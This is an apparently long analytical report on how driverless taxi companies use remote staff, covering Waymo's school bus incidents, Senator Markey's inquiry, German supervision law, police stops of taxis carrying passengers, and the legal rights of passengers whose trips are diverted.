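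An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle passed, the agent answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

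The school bus case shows that cars don't always reject bad advice. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that they reject advice that conflicts with what their sensors detect. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. At the school bus, the lane ahead may well have been clear. The danger was that a child might cross, and whether the car should wait depended on whether the bus's signals were active, which was the question it had sent to the agent. The car may have had no confident reading of its own to check the answer against.

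The veto is therefore likely to be weakest when the car most needs help. The car's software can catch an agent's mistake in a situation it could have resolved itself, but it has less to check the agent's answer against when it couldn't. The sensors still protect against obstacles in the road, but they offer less protection when the agent has misunderstood a traffic rule or a signal.

Markey's office suggested two other explanations, asking whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had left them with outdated information. The NTSB had already reported that the agent was in Michigan, so the concern about overseas staff doesn't fit. A slow connection also seems unlikely to explain the answer, because the car had stopped for the bus before it sent its query and the stop arms were still out when it drove off. Video that was half a second old should have shown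 the same thing. The NTSB has not said what the agent saw or why they answered as they did.

Waymo could make it harder for a single answer to send a car past a school bus by requiring a second agent to agree, or by making the car wait until its own sensors show that the stop arms have retracted. Either measure would sometimes hold up traffic behind a bus when no children are nearby. That seems acceptable, because the delay would last a minute or so, while moving too early could kill a child.

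Waymo's cars had passed school buses before without help from agents. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way.

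Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour between September 25 and November 14, 2025. By November 17, it had updated all 3,067 affected cars so that they would no longer prioritise getting out of the way over waiting for a bus with its signals on. In the January incident, eight weeks after the update, the car did stop. It then seems to have moved because of the agent's answer, though the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

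Austin's school district reported another incident on January 14, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026) described one on March 25. On November 9 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the update. Outsiders do not know how many of the cars in these incidents had asked an agent first. If many had, better software alone may not solve the problem.

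The NTSB may answer some of this, but Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo's policy is to decertify an agent immediately after a mistake and retrain them before they can take live requests again. But another agent could make the same mistake if the car's question or the video is part of the problem.

### What Markey's investigation established

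Markey's investigation relied on the companies' own answers. His staff obtained several of the latency figures through follow-up correspondence in March and published their report on March 31. At a Senate hearing on February 4, Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, had revealed when Markey questioned him that some of the company's agents worked overseas.

One of the report's main findings is that the companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. May Mobility argued that companies measure this differently, so the numbers would not be comparable and could mislead people. Waymo said that the raw number of requests was not material to how well its system performs, and that publishing it would help competitors.

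May Mobility's objection is reasonable. A car that requests help as a precaution will make more requests than one that does so only when stuck, and may be safer. But a regulator could define what counts as a request. Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan, and that would be a much better measure of how far the cars depend on people.

Motional gave the most informative partial answer. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved getting round unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% by early 2026. This suggests its cars have become better at handling obstacles, but without the total number of interactions, nobody can tell whether they need less help overall.

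The report also found that only Waymo has a substantial share of remote staff without an American driving licence. Markey's office argued that a foreign licence is no substitute, because the rules of the road vary. Waymo relies instead on its own training and tests. A test on school buses is probably more relevant to the job than a general driving test. Neither side offered figures on whether agents in the Philippines make more mistakes than those in Arizona and Michigan, which would be the most direct evidence.

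The biggest gap in the companies' answers concerns harm. Markey asked for details of any crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part, and only Motional answered directly, saying it had none. Waymo and May Mobility called the information confidential, and Zoox pointed to the crash reports it already files with the federal government. Aurora replied that its specialists only give advice. That is not a full answer, because the school bus case shows that an agent's advice can contribute to a dangerous manoeuvre.

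The report also says little about trip instructions. Its findings concern help with driving and do not address when staff may change a passenger's destination or end a ride.

In a letter to the head of NHTSA, Markey (2026) wrote that remote operators are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. Markey asked the agency to investigate how companies use them, but did not call for a ban on remote assistance. Miller's position is closer to Markey's than the tone of the report suggests. Miller makes a stronger case for remote assistance, arguing that without it, cars would either freeze in confusing situations or drive on with too much confidence. Miller also criticises the industry for playing down its use of remote staff.

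Markey also promised a bill that would set standards for where remote staff work, what qualifications they need, and latency, and would require companies to report on their operations, according to a press release (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Donnelly's *Remote assistance operators* describes proposed legislation that would also limit how many vehicles one person can oversee, but does not name the bill.

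A separate bill in the House of Representatives, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require remote assistants and remote drivers for commercial vehicles such as heavy trucks to work in the United States. The House transportation committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs On A U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). Time spent monitoring a vehicle would also count towards the legal limits on driving hours, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Waymo's taxis are ordinary passenger cars, so the bill would probably not affect its agents in the Philippines.

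### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has gone further than the United States in writing the remote worker's role into national law. Its Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021, requires driverless vehicles to have a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely approve certain manoeuvres and switch off the automated driving system but does not steer.

Suppose a van is blocking the lane and the only way round is across a solid white line. Because crossing it would break a traffic rule, the law requires the vehicle to put itself in a minimal risk condition first, then propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough information to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if that information is good enough and crossing the line would not endanger anyone. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would put people at risk, the vehicle must not carry it out and must remain in,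 or return to, a safe stopped state.

American companies describe a similar exchange, especially Motional and May Mobility, whose cars can propose a plan for an agent to approve. But companies in the United States choose this design and can change it, whereas German law requires that a remote operator be able to approve a manoeuvre and that the vehicle refuse a dangerous one.

A German supervisor must be able to switch the system off at any time, and the vehicle must then bring itself to a minimal risk condition. This power has no clear equivalent in the American letters. A dedicated command to stop safely could have helped staff with the Waymo that kept circling a car park in Scottsdale, though the car's software would still have had to carry out the stop.

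The German rules might not have prevented the mistake in Austin. They require a supervisor's approval when a vehicle needs to break a traffic rule to continue. The agent in Michigan was asked a question of fact, and after the agent answered "No", the software apparently treated driving past the bus as legal. If so, it would not have requested approval.

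## Taxis stopped for the police with passengers inside

Remote help with driving usually begins when the car sends a request. Waymo's staff may also step in because of what passengers are doing, even when the car doesn't need help driving. On July 6, 2026, they stopped a taxi in San Mateo, California, after seeing two passengers apparently firing a gun out of it. The passengers were 15-year-old boys, and the gun shot water beads.

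Almost all public information about the incident comes from the San Mateo Police Department, mainly its spokesperson, Jeanine Luna. Waymo declined to comment to one broadcaster and did not answer questions from several other news organisations, so the public account of what Waymo's staff saw and did is second-hand, from a police force that approved of the result.

### From the first call to the release

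A Waymo representative called the police at around 2:10 p.m. and said that two intoxicated people were shooting out of one of its cars, Luna told Phan (2026), in *Waymo calls San Mateo police on teens for drinking, shooting toy guns*. KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026) adds that Waymo had seen this on the cabin camera. Staff described a black firearm that the passengers kept raising and lowering, passed back and forth, and hid from people on the street. They also reported seeing a recoil, which would have made the gun appear to be firing.

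Waymo told the police where the car was, and someone at the company kept watching and updating officers. The car turned into a shopping centre car park on El Camino Real, near 20th Avenue, and stopped. Waymo had "remotely forced" it there and told officers it was doing so, according to *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (Ding, 2026). Luna said the company disabled the car and "used a ruse", telling the passengers that it was having trouble, so that officers could get into position.

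The police carried out a high-risk stop, the procedure for a car whose occupants may be armed. Petrow-Cohen (2026), in *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police*, described department video of at least five officers with weapons raised approaching the car with a police dog. 404 Media's *Cops Say Waymo Snitched on Teens for Allegedly Drinking* reported drawn guns, while Phan mentioned stun guns. Both may be right, since officers at such a stop can carry different weapons. The officers ordered the boys out and searched the car. During the stop, they could talk to a Waymo representative through the car's communication system.

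The boys cooperated, and nobody was hurt. Officers found an open container of alcohol and a painted-over toy gun. The police also published a photograph of two sports drink bottles full of orange water beads. Officers did not arrest the boys and handed them over to their parents. Luna told NPR (*Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, 2026) that any charges would depend on what the video from inside the car showed.

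### What alerted Waymo

Some coverage, including Petrow-Cohen's, said the Waymo itself had contacted the police. But Luna described a call from a company representative, and the details about the gun sound like they came from a person watching video. It is less clear what made that person look.

The police gave two different accounts of how Waymo found out. In the one NPR reported, Waymo's systems detected the behaviour, which triggered a safety response. But Luna told Phan she was not sure. The Next Web (2026) said both that remote monitors spotted the boys and that the cabin cameras flagged what looked like a real firearm. Waymo did not answer Ding's question about it.

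In San Mateo, software could well have noticed first and sent an alert that made someone open the video. A Waymo sent that kind of alert in December 2025, when a passenger gave birth on the way to a San Francisco hospital. The car detected "unusual activity" and a remote worker called to check on her, according to *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, a Bloomberg story published by TTNews.

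It is also plausible that someone on the street complained. A bystander photographed the boys hanging out of the windows, and Waymo says on its support page that staff may review video after someone reports an issue. Stumpf, in *Don't Get Too Rowdy In A Waymo, Kids*, gives riders hanging out of windows as an example of the urgent circumstances in which Waymo opens the live feed. The boys may have attracted attention by doing this before anyone saw the gun.

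It seems less likely that an employee was watching the ride from the start, because Waymo has far more cars than remote assistance agents. It might have enough rider support staff to watch more of the cars, but it has not published how many it employs.

If software raised the alarm, how many innocent passengers staff end up watching depends on the software's sensitivity. Waymo has not published what behaviour triggers an alert or what share of alerts turn out to be harmless. If a bystander complained instead, the case raises fewer questions about routine monitoring, because someone outside the company had already thought the boys' behaviour worth reporting.

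### Who stopped the car, and whether the boys could leave

The accounts also disagree about the order of events. NPR reported that Waymo disabled the car and then contacted the police. Luna's remarks to Phan put the call first, and she said that Waymo had disabled the vehicle "for us". Stumpf wrote that the police coordinated the stop with help from Waymo's operations team. ABC News' *Waymo calls police on teens for drinking, shooting toy guns* (2026) reported that the police stopped the vehicle, but this is probably loose wording, because the police credit Waymo with the stop in the post it quotes.

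Waymo was enforcing its own rules if it stopped the car before calling the police, much as a taxi driver might pull over and refuse to go on. But if it stopped the car because officers wanted it to, it was carrying out part of a police operation remotely. The call and the stop may have been only a minute or two apart, and Waymo's logs would show which came first.

Luna told Ding that the boys "were not locked in", and told NPR that they had every right to get out before the police arrived but did not. But 97.1 The River's *Waymo car delivers misbehaving teens to California police* reported that the car had remotely prevented them from leaving. Luna's statements are better evidence because she was speaking for the officers who were there. The radio station may have taken "disabled" to mean that the doors were locked as well.

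Still, the unlocked doors gave the boys less freedom than Luna's answer suggests. People who think their taxi has broken down will usually stay in it for a few minutes to see whether it starts again, especially if support staff are talking to them. The boys were free to open the doors, but they didn't know that the police were coming. (The next section deals with whether a company may lawfully hold passengers this way.)

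The evidence for the ruse is a police statement in which Luna repeated what Waymo had told officers. "Oh the car is having trouble" was her paraphrase of what the passengers heard. KTVU's version is slightly different, with the operator telling them that the vehicle was having issues and was disabled. If so, the message was partly true, because the car wasn't going anywhere, but the reason given was false. Waymo has not confirmed either version, and it did not tell Ding whether the boys knew that the car was being pulled over.

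The word "disabled" also comes from the police, and it probably makes the command sound more technical than it was. The car's communication system still had power, since officers used it to talk to Waymo. No account describes staff shutting the car down in traffic.

### Advice, control and a shopping centre car park

Waymo's *Advice, not control*, published five months before the San Mateo stop, describes the company's remote agents as advising the car when it asks for help. The San Mateo stop seems to directly contradict that description. Nobody has suggested that the car was confused about the road, and it ended up somewhere its passengers had not chosen, because company staff wanted it there.

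Both can be true if Waymo's statement covers only the driving task. In San Mateo, staff decided to end the trip early and perhaps also chose the car park. As far as anyone has reported, the software did the rest, including finding the entrance and watching for pedestrians. The industry does not count this as remote driving.

A second way to reconcile them is that the instruction came from rider support, while Waymo's statement is about remote assistance. Luna spoke only of a "Waymo rep". This explanation fails if the event response team, which is part of remote assistance, took over. Even then, the distinction between driving and trip instructions would still hold.

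The phrase "when the car asks" is the hardest part to reconcile with this case. Even if software flagged the boys' behaviour, an alert about passengers is not a request for driving advice. There is also no sign that the car could have rejected an instruction to end the trip.

The San Mateo stop is therefore consistent with Waymo's statement, but only in a narrow sense that most passengers would not guess from the statement's title. Passengers probably care less about who operates the brakes than about whether the car will take them where they asked to go. Waymo could clear this up by adding a sentence saying that its staff do not drive the cars but can end a trip or change where it goes. The passenger safety plan it filed in California already says that staff can end trips, so telling passengers more prominently would disclose little new information.

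The police accounts contain no sign that a worker steered the car into the parking space or chose when it braked. A log showing either would be stronger evidence against Waymo.

### A real rifle in San Francisco

Two months later, Waymo stopped another taxi over a gun, this time a real one. Two young people were riding through San Francisco's Outer Richmond neighbourhood with an AR-style rifle shortly before 4 a.m. in early September. *Pair of Juveniles Arrested After Waymo Reports 'AR-Style' Ghost Gun to SFPD* (Ruskin, 2026) places the incident on 40th Avenue on September 3, but *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle* (Landymore, 2026) dates it to September 4.

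Waymo said more than it had in July. A spokesperson told the *Los Angeles Times* that the company had detected a "violation of our terms of service involving a firearm", according to Landymore. Waymo pulled the car over and then alerted the emergency services. "Detected" could again mean that either software or a person noticed first. There is no published account of what staff told the passengers or whether the doors were locked.

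San Francisco police made a high-risk stop, as officers had in San Mateo. They found the rifle, an untraceable homemade firearm known as a ghost gun, along with mace spray and suspected marijuana. *Waymo Alerts San Francisco Police to Armed Juveniles Riding in Driverless Vehicle* (2026) describes the rifle as loaded. Officers arrested both passengers, a boy and a girl, and booked them into the city's juvenile detention centre. They face charges of illegally possessing a firearm.

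Nobody has reported that these two fired the rifle or threatened anyone with it. Waymo bans weapons from its cars, so having one on board was enough to end the ride. A human driver who saw a rifle on the back seat at that hour might have been too frightened to do more than keep driving and call the police later. The remote worker could stop the car and report the gun from out of its range. This is probably the strongest argument for letting staff end a trip without asking the passengers.

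Of the two objects Waymo reported in these incidents, one was a toy and one was a real weapon. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often its staff judge such objects correctly. Outsiders also don't know how many times staff judged a suspicious object harmless, or how many police stops never reached the news. If Waymo published how often it reports a weapon and how often officers find one, people could judge whether the San Mateo incident was unusual.

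### The burglar nobody stopped

In June 2026 a burglar broke into a yoga studio in San Francisco, stole activewear and escaped in a Waymo. Ruskin calls it the city's first case of a suspected thief using one as a getaway car. Neither Ruskin nor Ding mentions Waymo intervening during the ride or the police trying to stop the car.

That isn't surprising, because there may have been nothing unusual to see. A passenger with an armful of leggings could be coming from a shop or the gym. The rifle and the toy gun were visible inside the cabin, whereas this man committed his crime in a building before he got in. A human driver might have heard an alarm or noticed that he was in a hurry, and could have refused to take him. But many drivers would have noticed nothing, and one who did might have thought it safer to drive him than to argue.

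Waymo could in principle have diverted this car as well, if the police had learned which one it was while the man was still inside. Police in Los Angeles did stop a Waymo in 2025, after a suspect allegedly robbed a grocery store and got into it. According to Newswav's *Burglary suspect makes escape in self-driving Waymo*, officers followed the car and switched on their emergency lights, and it pulled over automatically, so nobody at Waymo had to recognise the suspect.

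The San Francisco car may be more useful as a source of evidence. The studio's own video shows a light-coloured hooded sweatshirt but not the suspect's face, and a camera inside the taxi could have had a much closer view. Someone must also have booked the ride through the app, although a thief could use a stolen phone or another person's account. Investigators would need to ask for the video before Waymo deletes it, and Newswav notes that Waymo does not publicly disclose how long it keeps recordings.

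### Passengers who will not wake up

Staff calls to the emergency services about sleeping passengers are much more common than news reports of incidents involving guns. Usually the car has parked at the destination as planned, but the passenger does not get out. A remote worker tries to wake them through the speakers and checks the cabin cameras. If the passenger does not respond, company rules often require a 911 call.

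Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo in Los Angeles on the way home from a birthday party. The ride should have taken six minutes. A Waymo worker tried repeatedly to wake him, then called 911. He woke nearly an hour after the ride had ended, as firefighters were opening the door. He was fine, and he paid only the original $8 fare.

Austin's emergency services call these incidents "sleepers". Roger Patterson, a commander with the city's ambulance service, said they recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, or 11 a month. About 3% of the calls, or around three, required taking the passenger to hospital. Austin officials said at a public meeting that San Francisco had 250 similar incidents in 2025, or about 21 a month. That figure is less certain than Austin's because San Francisco did not disclose a number when Bloomberg asked, and the two cities may not count the same things.

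During the early trials, San Francisco officials complained to the state regulator about three incidents within a couple of months, according to Digital Trends' *Robotaxis have a passenger problem that no one thought of*. In each, Cruise's staff had called 911 because a passenger did not answer the voice link, and police officers and firefighters arrived to find the passenger asleep.

A taxi driver can try to wake a passenger by shouting or shaking them by the shoulder. If the passenger still doesn't wake, the driver knows that something is wrong and can tell the dispatcher whether the person is breathing. A remote worker can only shout, and when the worker can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. They are right to do so, but a deep sleeper can then tie up a crew that someone else needs.

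Companies could send a worker to knock on the window, just as they already pay gig workers to shut doors that passengers have left open. But waiting even ten minutes could be fatal if the passenger's heart has stopped, so this would be safe only once staff had established that the passenger was breathing normally. A camera or sensor that could reliably detect breathing would therefore reduce these calls more than a louder speaker would.

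Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, argues that companies have less incentive to solve such problems when someone else takes responsibility for them. Austin bears most of the cost of 99 calls. I would be wary of charging companies for unnecessary callouts, because although this would shift some of the cost to them, it might also make staff hesitate to call for help for the few passengers who are seriously ill.

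### What a driver might have noticed in San Mateo

Bruce Schneier, a security and privacy expert at the University of Toronto, compared monitoring a driverless taxi to a human driver watching passengers in the rear-view mirror. Taxi drivers do watch their passengers, and many cars on services like Uber have cameras pointing at the back seat. But passengers can see a human driver. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told NPR that being in a car without another person "makes you think it's private".

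The boys might not have started shooting with an adult in the front seat. If they had, the driver would have had clues that the gun was a toy, because there were bottles of bright orange beads in the car and a gel blaster sounds nothing like a firearm. The driver could also have asked what they were doing, told them to stop, or made them get out.

Waymo's staff had some of the same options. They could speak into the cabin, and the company can access live sound as well as video, according to Stumpf. A real gun fired in a car is painfully loud, so a few seconds of sound might have shown whether the gun was real. The police did not say in any of their accounts whether anyone at Waymo was listening. The staff may also have started watching after the shooting had stopped, or they may have had sound and not trusted it.

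A driver could also have mistaken the toy for a real gun. Someone had painted over it, and Luna said that young people often paint such guns black to make them look real. A driver has little time to study what might be a loaded gun a few feet behind them, and good reason not to start an argument. Objects are harder to identify remotely, but the remote worker was safe and could keep watching or ask a colleague for a second opinion instead of deciding in a panic.

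The danger grows when the staff's interpretation reaches the police. Luna said that officers had received a report of a firearm "being shot from a moving vehicle", so they were unlikely to be expecting a toy. If one of the boys had picked up the toy to hide it or to show that it was harmless, the officers could have taken this as a threat and fired. Nobody was hurt, but that depended on how two 15-year-olds who had been drinking behaved in front of armed officers.

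The ruse kept two people who might have had a gun from wandering into a shopping centre, and it gave officers time to position themselves. But it also added danger, because the boys had no warning and no reason to put the toy down before the police appeared. Once the officers were in place, Waymo could probably have told the boys over the speakers to put the object on the floor and keep their hands in view, since the officers could talk to a Waymo representative through the car. It is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone did this.

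Calling the police was still reasonable, given what the staff thought they had seen. Waiting for certainty would have been indefensible if the gun had been real. Staff could improve these calls by telling the dispatcher whether anyone heard a shot, whether the object might be a toy, and how old the passengers look. Luna mentioned the recoil and the apparent drunkenness in published remarks, but not whether Waymo said the passengers were teenagers.

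Waymo's staff have been more open with people in other incidents. In March 2024 a man got into the driver's seat of an empty Waymo in Los Angeles and tried to put it into drive, but could not work the controls. A Waymo representative warned him over the speakers to get out and, when he stayed, called the police, who arrested him, according to LAPD's *Suspect Arrested in Attempt Vehicle Theft of Fully Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service Vehicle* (2024). There was no sign of a weapon, so telling him that staff were watching was much less risky.

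A 911 call can give police a lot of context, as Waymo's did in another case involving a gun in November 2026. Stefano Scalia, a former firearms instructor, got into a Waymo in San Francisco's North Beach and found a loaded handgun on the back seat. He unloaded it and contacted support. An event response specialist spoke to him before calling 911, then told the operator that the rider was innocent, had found the gun when he got in, and had already made it safe (Paoletto, 2026, *Waymo Passenger Finds Loaded Handgun Riding Shotgun In Autonomous Taxi*). Officers met him and took the gun away.

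This case was much easier because the passenger had reported the gun himself. Even so, Scalia said support had implied the gun was his, and Waymo is reviewing how its staff responded, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Waymo Reviews Customer Service After Rider Finds Loaded Gun in Robotaxi* (2026). Waymo used its trip data to identify the rider it believed was responsible for the weapon. In July, staff relying on its cameras had reported a toy as a firearm, but in November a real gun apparently went unnoticed on the back seat until the next passenger found it.

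## Passengers' rights when the company changes the trip

A driverless taxi company in the United States faces fairly low legal risk when it ends a ride, tells the passengers why and lets them get out. The risk is higher if it deceives them, locks them in or drives them somewhere they did not agree to go. A real emergency can justify going further, but how much further is unclear because the most relevant law comes from cases about human drivers, aircraft and parcels.

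### What passengers agree to

In its terms of service dated October 25, Waymo (2023) reserved the right to end a person's use of the service at any time, without notice and at its sole discretion. It also warned that passengers might not always reach their destinations, for example because of a flat tyre.

The same terms ban weapons and "anything that resembles a weapon, e.g. toy gun". Waymo's rider rules forbid drinking in the car and, outside the Phoenix area, require anyone under 18 to ride with an adult. If these rules were in force in July 2026, Waymo had three reasons to end the San Mateo boys' ride, even if its staff had known the gun was a toy.

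However, the 2023 terms do not expressly allow Waymo to take passengers somewhere else to meet the police. Ending a taxi ride would normally mean stopping and letting people out. Waymo could argue that the car has to stop somewhere, and that a car park is safer than the side of a busy road. That is a good argument for a short detour to the nearest suitable place, but a poor one if staff direct the car past several suitable places to reach one the police prefer.

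It is also unclear whether the terms would bind a 15-year-old. Only adults may accept them, and account holders must make sure their guests agree to them too. California generally lets minors cancel their contracts, and a teenager riding on an adult's account may never have seen the terms.

For adults, the terms limit Waymo's total liability to the price of the ride, with exceptions that include fraud and intentional misconduct. If staff deliberately diverted a passenger under a false pretext, the passenger could argue that the limit does not apply. But the passenger would probably have to argue this in confidential arbitration, unless they had opted out within 30 days of accepting the terms or their claim was small enough for small claims court.

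Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* similarly ban alcohol, weapons and using the car in any crime, and allow Tesla to suspend or end a rider's access for breaking them. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) adds that the company's two-seat robotaxi may pull over or cancel the ride if passengers misuse their seat belts. Neither document mentions taking riders to the police, although Tesla's operators can change a car's destination.

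Zoox asks riders for the most obedience. Its manual tells them to follow support staff's instructions "at all times" and to cooperate with police officers. It also asks them to stay seated after an unexpected stop. A rider who did all this would wait in the taxi for the police even if the doors were unlocked.

### Cabin video and the police

The table compares the privacy policy that Waymo (2026) updated on August 25, Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* and Zoox's rider manual. The entry on Waymo's live video comes from a support page quoted in 404 Media's *Cops Say Waymo Snitched on Teens*.

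| | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin video | Records during trips. Staff may watch live in "more urgent circumstances" | Off by default. Used for support requests, occupancy checks and emergencies | Records at all times. Staff watch live as needed |
| Cabin sound | Records during voice calls with support, or when a rider turns on the microphone | Sends sound to Tesla during support calls and safety events | Staff listen live as needed. Zoox records support calls |
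| Sharing data with the police | To comply with legal requests, enforce its agreements, or protect people and property | To comply with legal requests, or to stop activity that Tesla considers illegal or unethical | No rule in the rider manual |

Tesla collects less data by default than the other two, though it collects more from riders in its invitation-only early access programme. It gives itself the most freedom to share data. It may do so to stop activity that it judges, "in our sole discretion", to pose a risk of being illegal, unethical or "legally actionable". Waymo's policy is narrower but would still cover a report of someone firing a gun from a car.

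Waymo has made this use of rider data more explicit. In its November 2025 policy, Waymo said it used personal data to handle matters including fraud, collisions, complaints and breaches of its agreements. By August 2026 it had added security threats, abuse and illegal activity. Waymo could have made the change before or after the San Mateo incident. The new wording may make little practical difference, because the earlier version already allowed Waymo to use data to protect other people's safety.

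The limits on sound may explain why nobody at Waymo reported hearing the toy gun. Waymo said in its 2024 help page *Cameras inside the car* that the cabin microphones were active only if a rider or employee had started a support call. If that was still true in July 2026, staff could watch the boys but not hear them until a call began.

Waymo expects police who want footage to follow a formal legal process. Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You're Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant* notes that the company doesn't disclose how often it hands footage over. Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her* mentions at least nine search warrants in San Francisco and Arizona, and says gag orders often hide others. Google's transparency report doesn't show how often either. According to NPR, its total of nearly 290,000 government requests in the first half of 2025 covers all of Google's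 platforms as well as Waymo.

A warrant requirement gives passengers little protection when the company contacts the police first. In San Mateo, Waymo staff described the boys' behaviour to officers during the ride. Waymo could insist on a warrant for the recording and still tell the police everything its staff had seen.

### When a diversion becomes false imprisonment

False imprisonment is a civil wrong for which the person held can claim damages. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that many courts follow, the defendant must intend to confine someone within fixed boundaries, the defendant's act must confine them, and the person must know about the confinement or be harmed by it.

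A diversion differs from a breakdown because it is intentional. The Waymo that circled a car park in Scottsdale kept Mike Johns inside for several minutes, but nobody at the company meant it to. A worker who sends a car somewhere so that its passengers will be there when the police arrive does intend to keep them there. According to guidance from New Jersey Courts, a defendant who honestly believed an arrest was justified can still be liable.

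States differ on what counts as confinement. California's verdict form, *CACI No. VF-1400. False Imprisonment* (Judicial Council of California, 2023), includes fraud and deceit alongside force and physical barriers, and has a separate question about consent. Utah's *CV1720 False Imprisonment* (Utah Courts, 2025) covers any action that would reasonably lead someone to believe they are not free to leave.

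The company may also have a legal right to hold the passenger. California lets a private person arrest someone for an offence committed in their presence, though it is uncertain whether a worker watching by video would qualify. Another California verdict form, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-1401. False Imprisonment* (2023), deals with defendants who claim a right to detain someone for investigation. Shops rely on such a right when they stop suspected thieves, but a taxi company could not assume it has the same one.

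It is unclear whether any court or regulator has ruled on a diversion like the one in San Mateo. *When Your Self-driving Cab Calls the Cops on You*, Mehta's legal commentary from the following week, cites no ruling. The California Public Utilities Commission's approval of Waymo's safety plan in August did not settle when the company may divert a passenger.

Three older cases come closer than most:

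- In the California Court of Appeal's *Scofield v. Critical Air Medicine, Inc* (1996), an air ambulance company had flown two children after misrepresenting its authority to carry them. The court held that deceit can amount to confinement and that a victim may learn of it afterwards. The jury had awarded each child $60,000.
- The Hawaii Intermediate Court of Appeals (1982) considered a claim by a woman who had agreed to go to a store with a man if he brought her straight back. He did, but then suddenly drove off with her still in the car and its door open.
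- In Abourezk v. New York Airlines (1990), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by a former US senator whose airline had refused to let him off a delayed plane.

Suppose a passenger is on the way home when remote staff see what looks like a gun, send the car to a car park and call the police. The passenger's claim depends heavily on what happens after the car is diverted and the police are called.

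Once the car has stopped, a passenger has little basis for a complaint if the doors are unlocked and staff truthfully explain that the ride is over. Under the Restatement, a person who knows of a reasonable way out is not confined. But if staff say "The police are coming, so stay where you are" instead of "The police are coming, and you can get out", the passenger could reasonably believe that they are not free to go.

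The outcome is less clear if the doors are unlocked but staff give a false reason for stopping. San Mateo was probably such a case, since the boys were reportedly told the car was having trouble. Waymo could argue that the lie affected only whether the boys wanted to leave, and that either could have opened a door at any time. The boys could reply that they agreed to wait because they thought the car had a fault, and would have decided differently if they had known armed officers were on the way.

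Waymo's instructions support the boys' argument. In its rider rules, Waymo tells passengers to stay in the car during an emergency unless they urgently need to get out, and it gives similar advice on a 2024 help page for when a car pulls over unexpectedly. A false report of a fault therefore works partly because careful passengers follow the safety advice. Waymo also told riders on the help page that support would contact them if the police interrupted their trip, so most people would expect an honest explanation.

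Scofield makes this claim more plausible in California than in states that require a physical barrier or a threat. But the children in that case were on an aircraft, so they couldn't have left even if they had discovered the deception. A court could reasonably decide that two teenagers beside an unlocked door were never confined. They would have a better case if staff had lied about the fault and also told them to stay inside.

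Locking the doors makes the claim much stronger. The company might still argue that the passenger could have used a manual release, such as Zoox's emergency handle or the lever in Tesla's Cybercab, which opens the door mechanically when pulled all the way up. That argument would help only if the passenger knew about the release. Tesla also tells riders to use the mechanical release only in an emergency or when the car has no power, and warns that it can damage the window. A passenger who obeys that warning could fairly say they had no reasonable way out. The company would then have to show that it had a right to hold them, and it could justify more if it saw what looked like a gun than if it saw an open bottle of beer.

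Whether the doors are locked matters much less if the car keeps moving past the destination, because few people would jump out of a moving car. Under the Colorado Judicial Branch's jury instructions, a person counts as restricted if they believe physical barriers confine them and they know of no way out without an unreasonable risk of harm.

The length and purpose of the extra journey would matter too. Passengers accept some delay when they board any vehicle, so a car that drives round the block to find a parking space is not imprisoning anyone. Driving a passenger to a police station for ten minutes against their wishes is much closer to the Hawaii case. The company can say that the passenger had a way to get out if "Pull over" still works, but not if staff have overridden the button. The same reasoning applies to the San Mateo journey before the car stopped, although it isn't clear whether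 the boys noticed that they were going the wrong way.

Companies could avoid most of these claims by stopping at the nearest safe place, unlocking the doors and telling passengers the real reason. A suspected gun is a fair exception, since a truthful warning could give an armed passenger time to prepare or to walk into a crowd. But staff can openly end a ride over drinking, smoking or refusing to wear a seat belt, as a bus driver would.

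### When the company acts for the police

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches and seizures, but it restricts only the government and people acting for it. In United States v. Jacobsen (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the employees' search did not violate the amendment, and that the agents needed no warrant to examine what the employees had already found.

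By the same reasoning, Waymo needs no warrant to watch its own cabin video, end a ride or call 911. Passengers who object would have to rely on their contract, privacy law or a claim such as false imprisonment.

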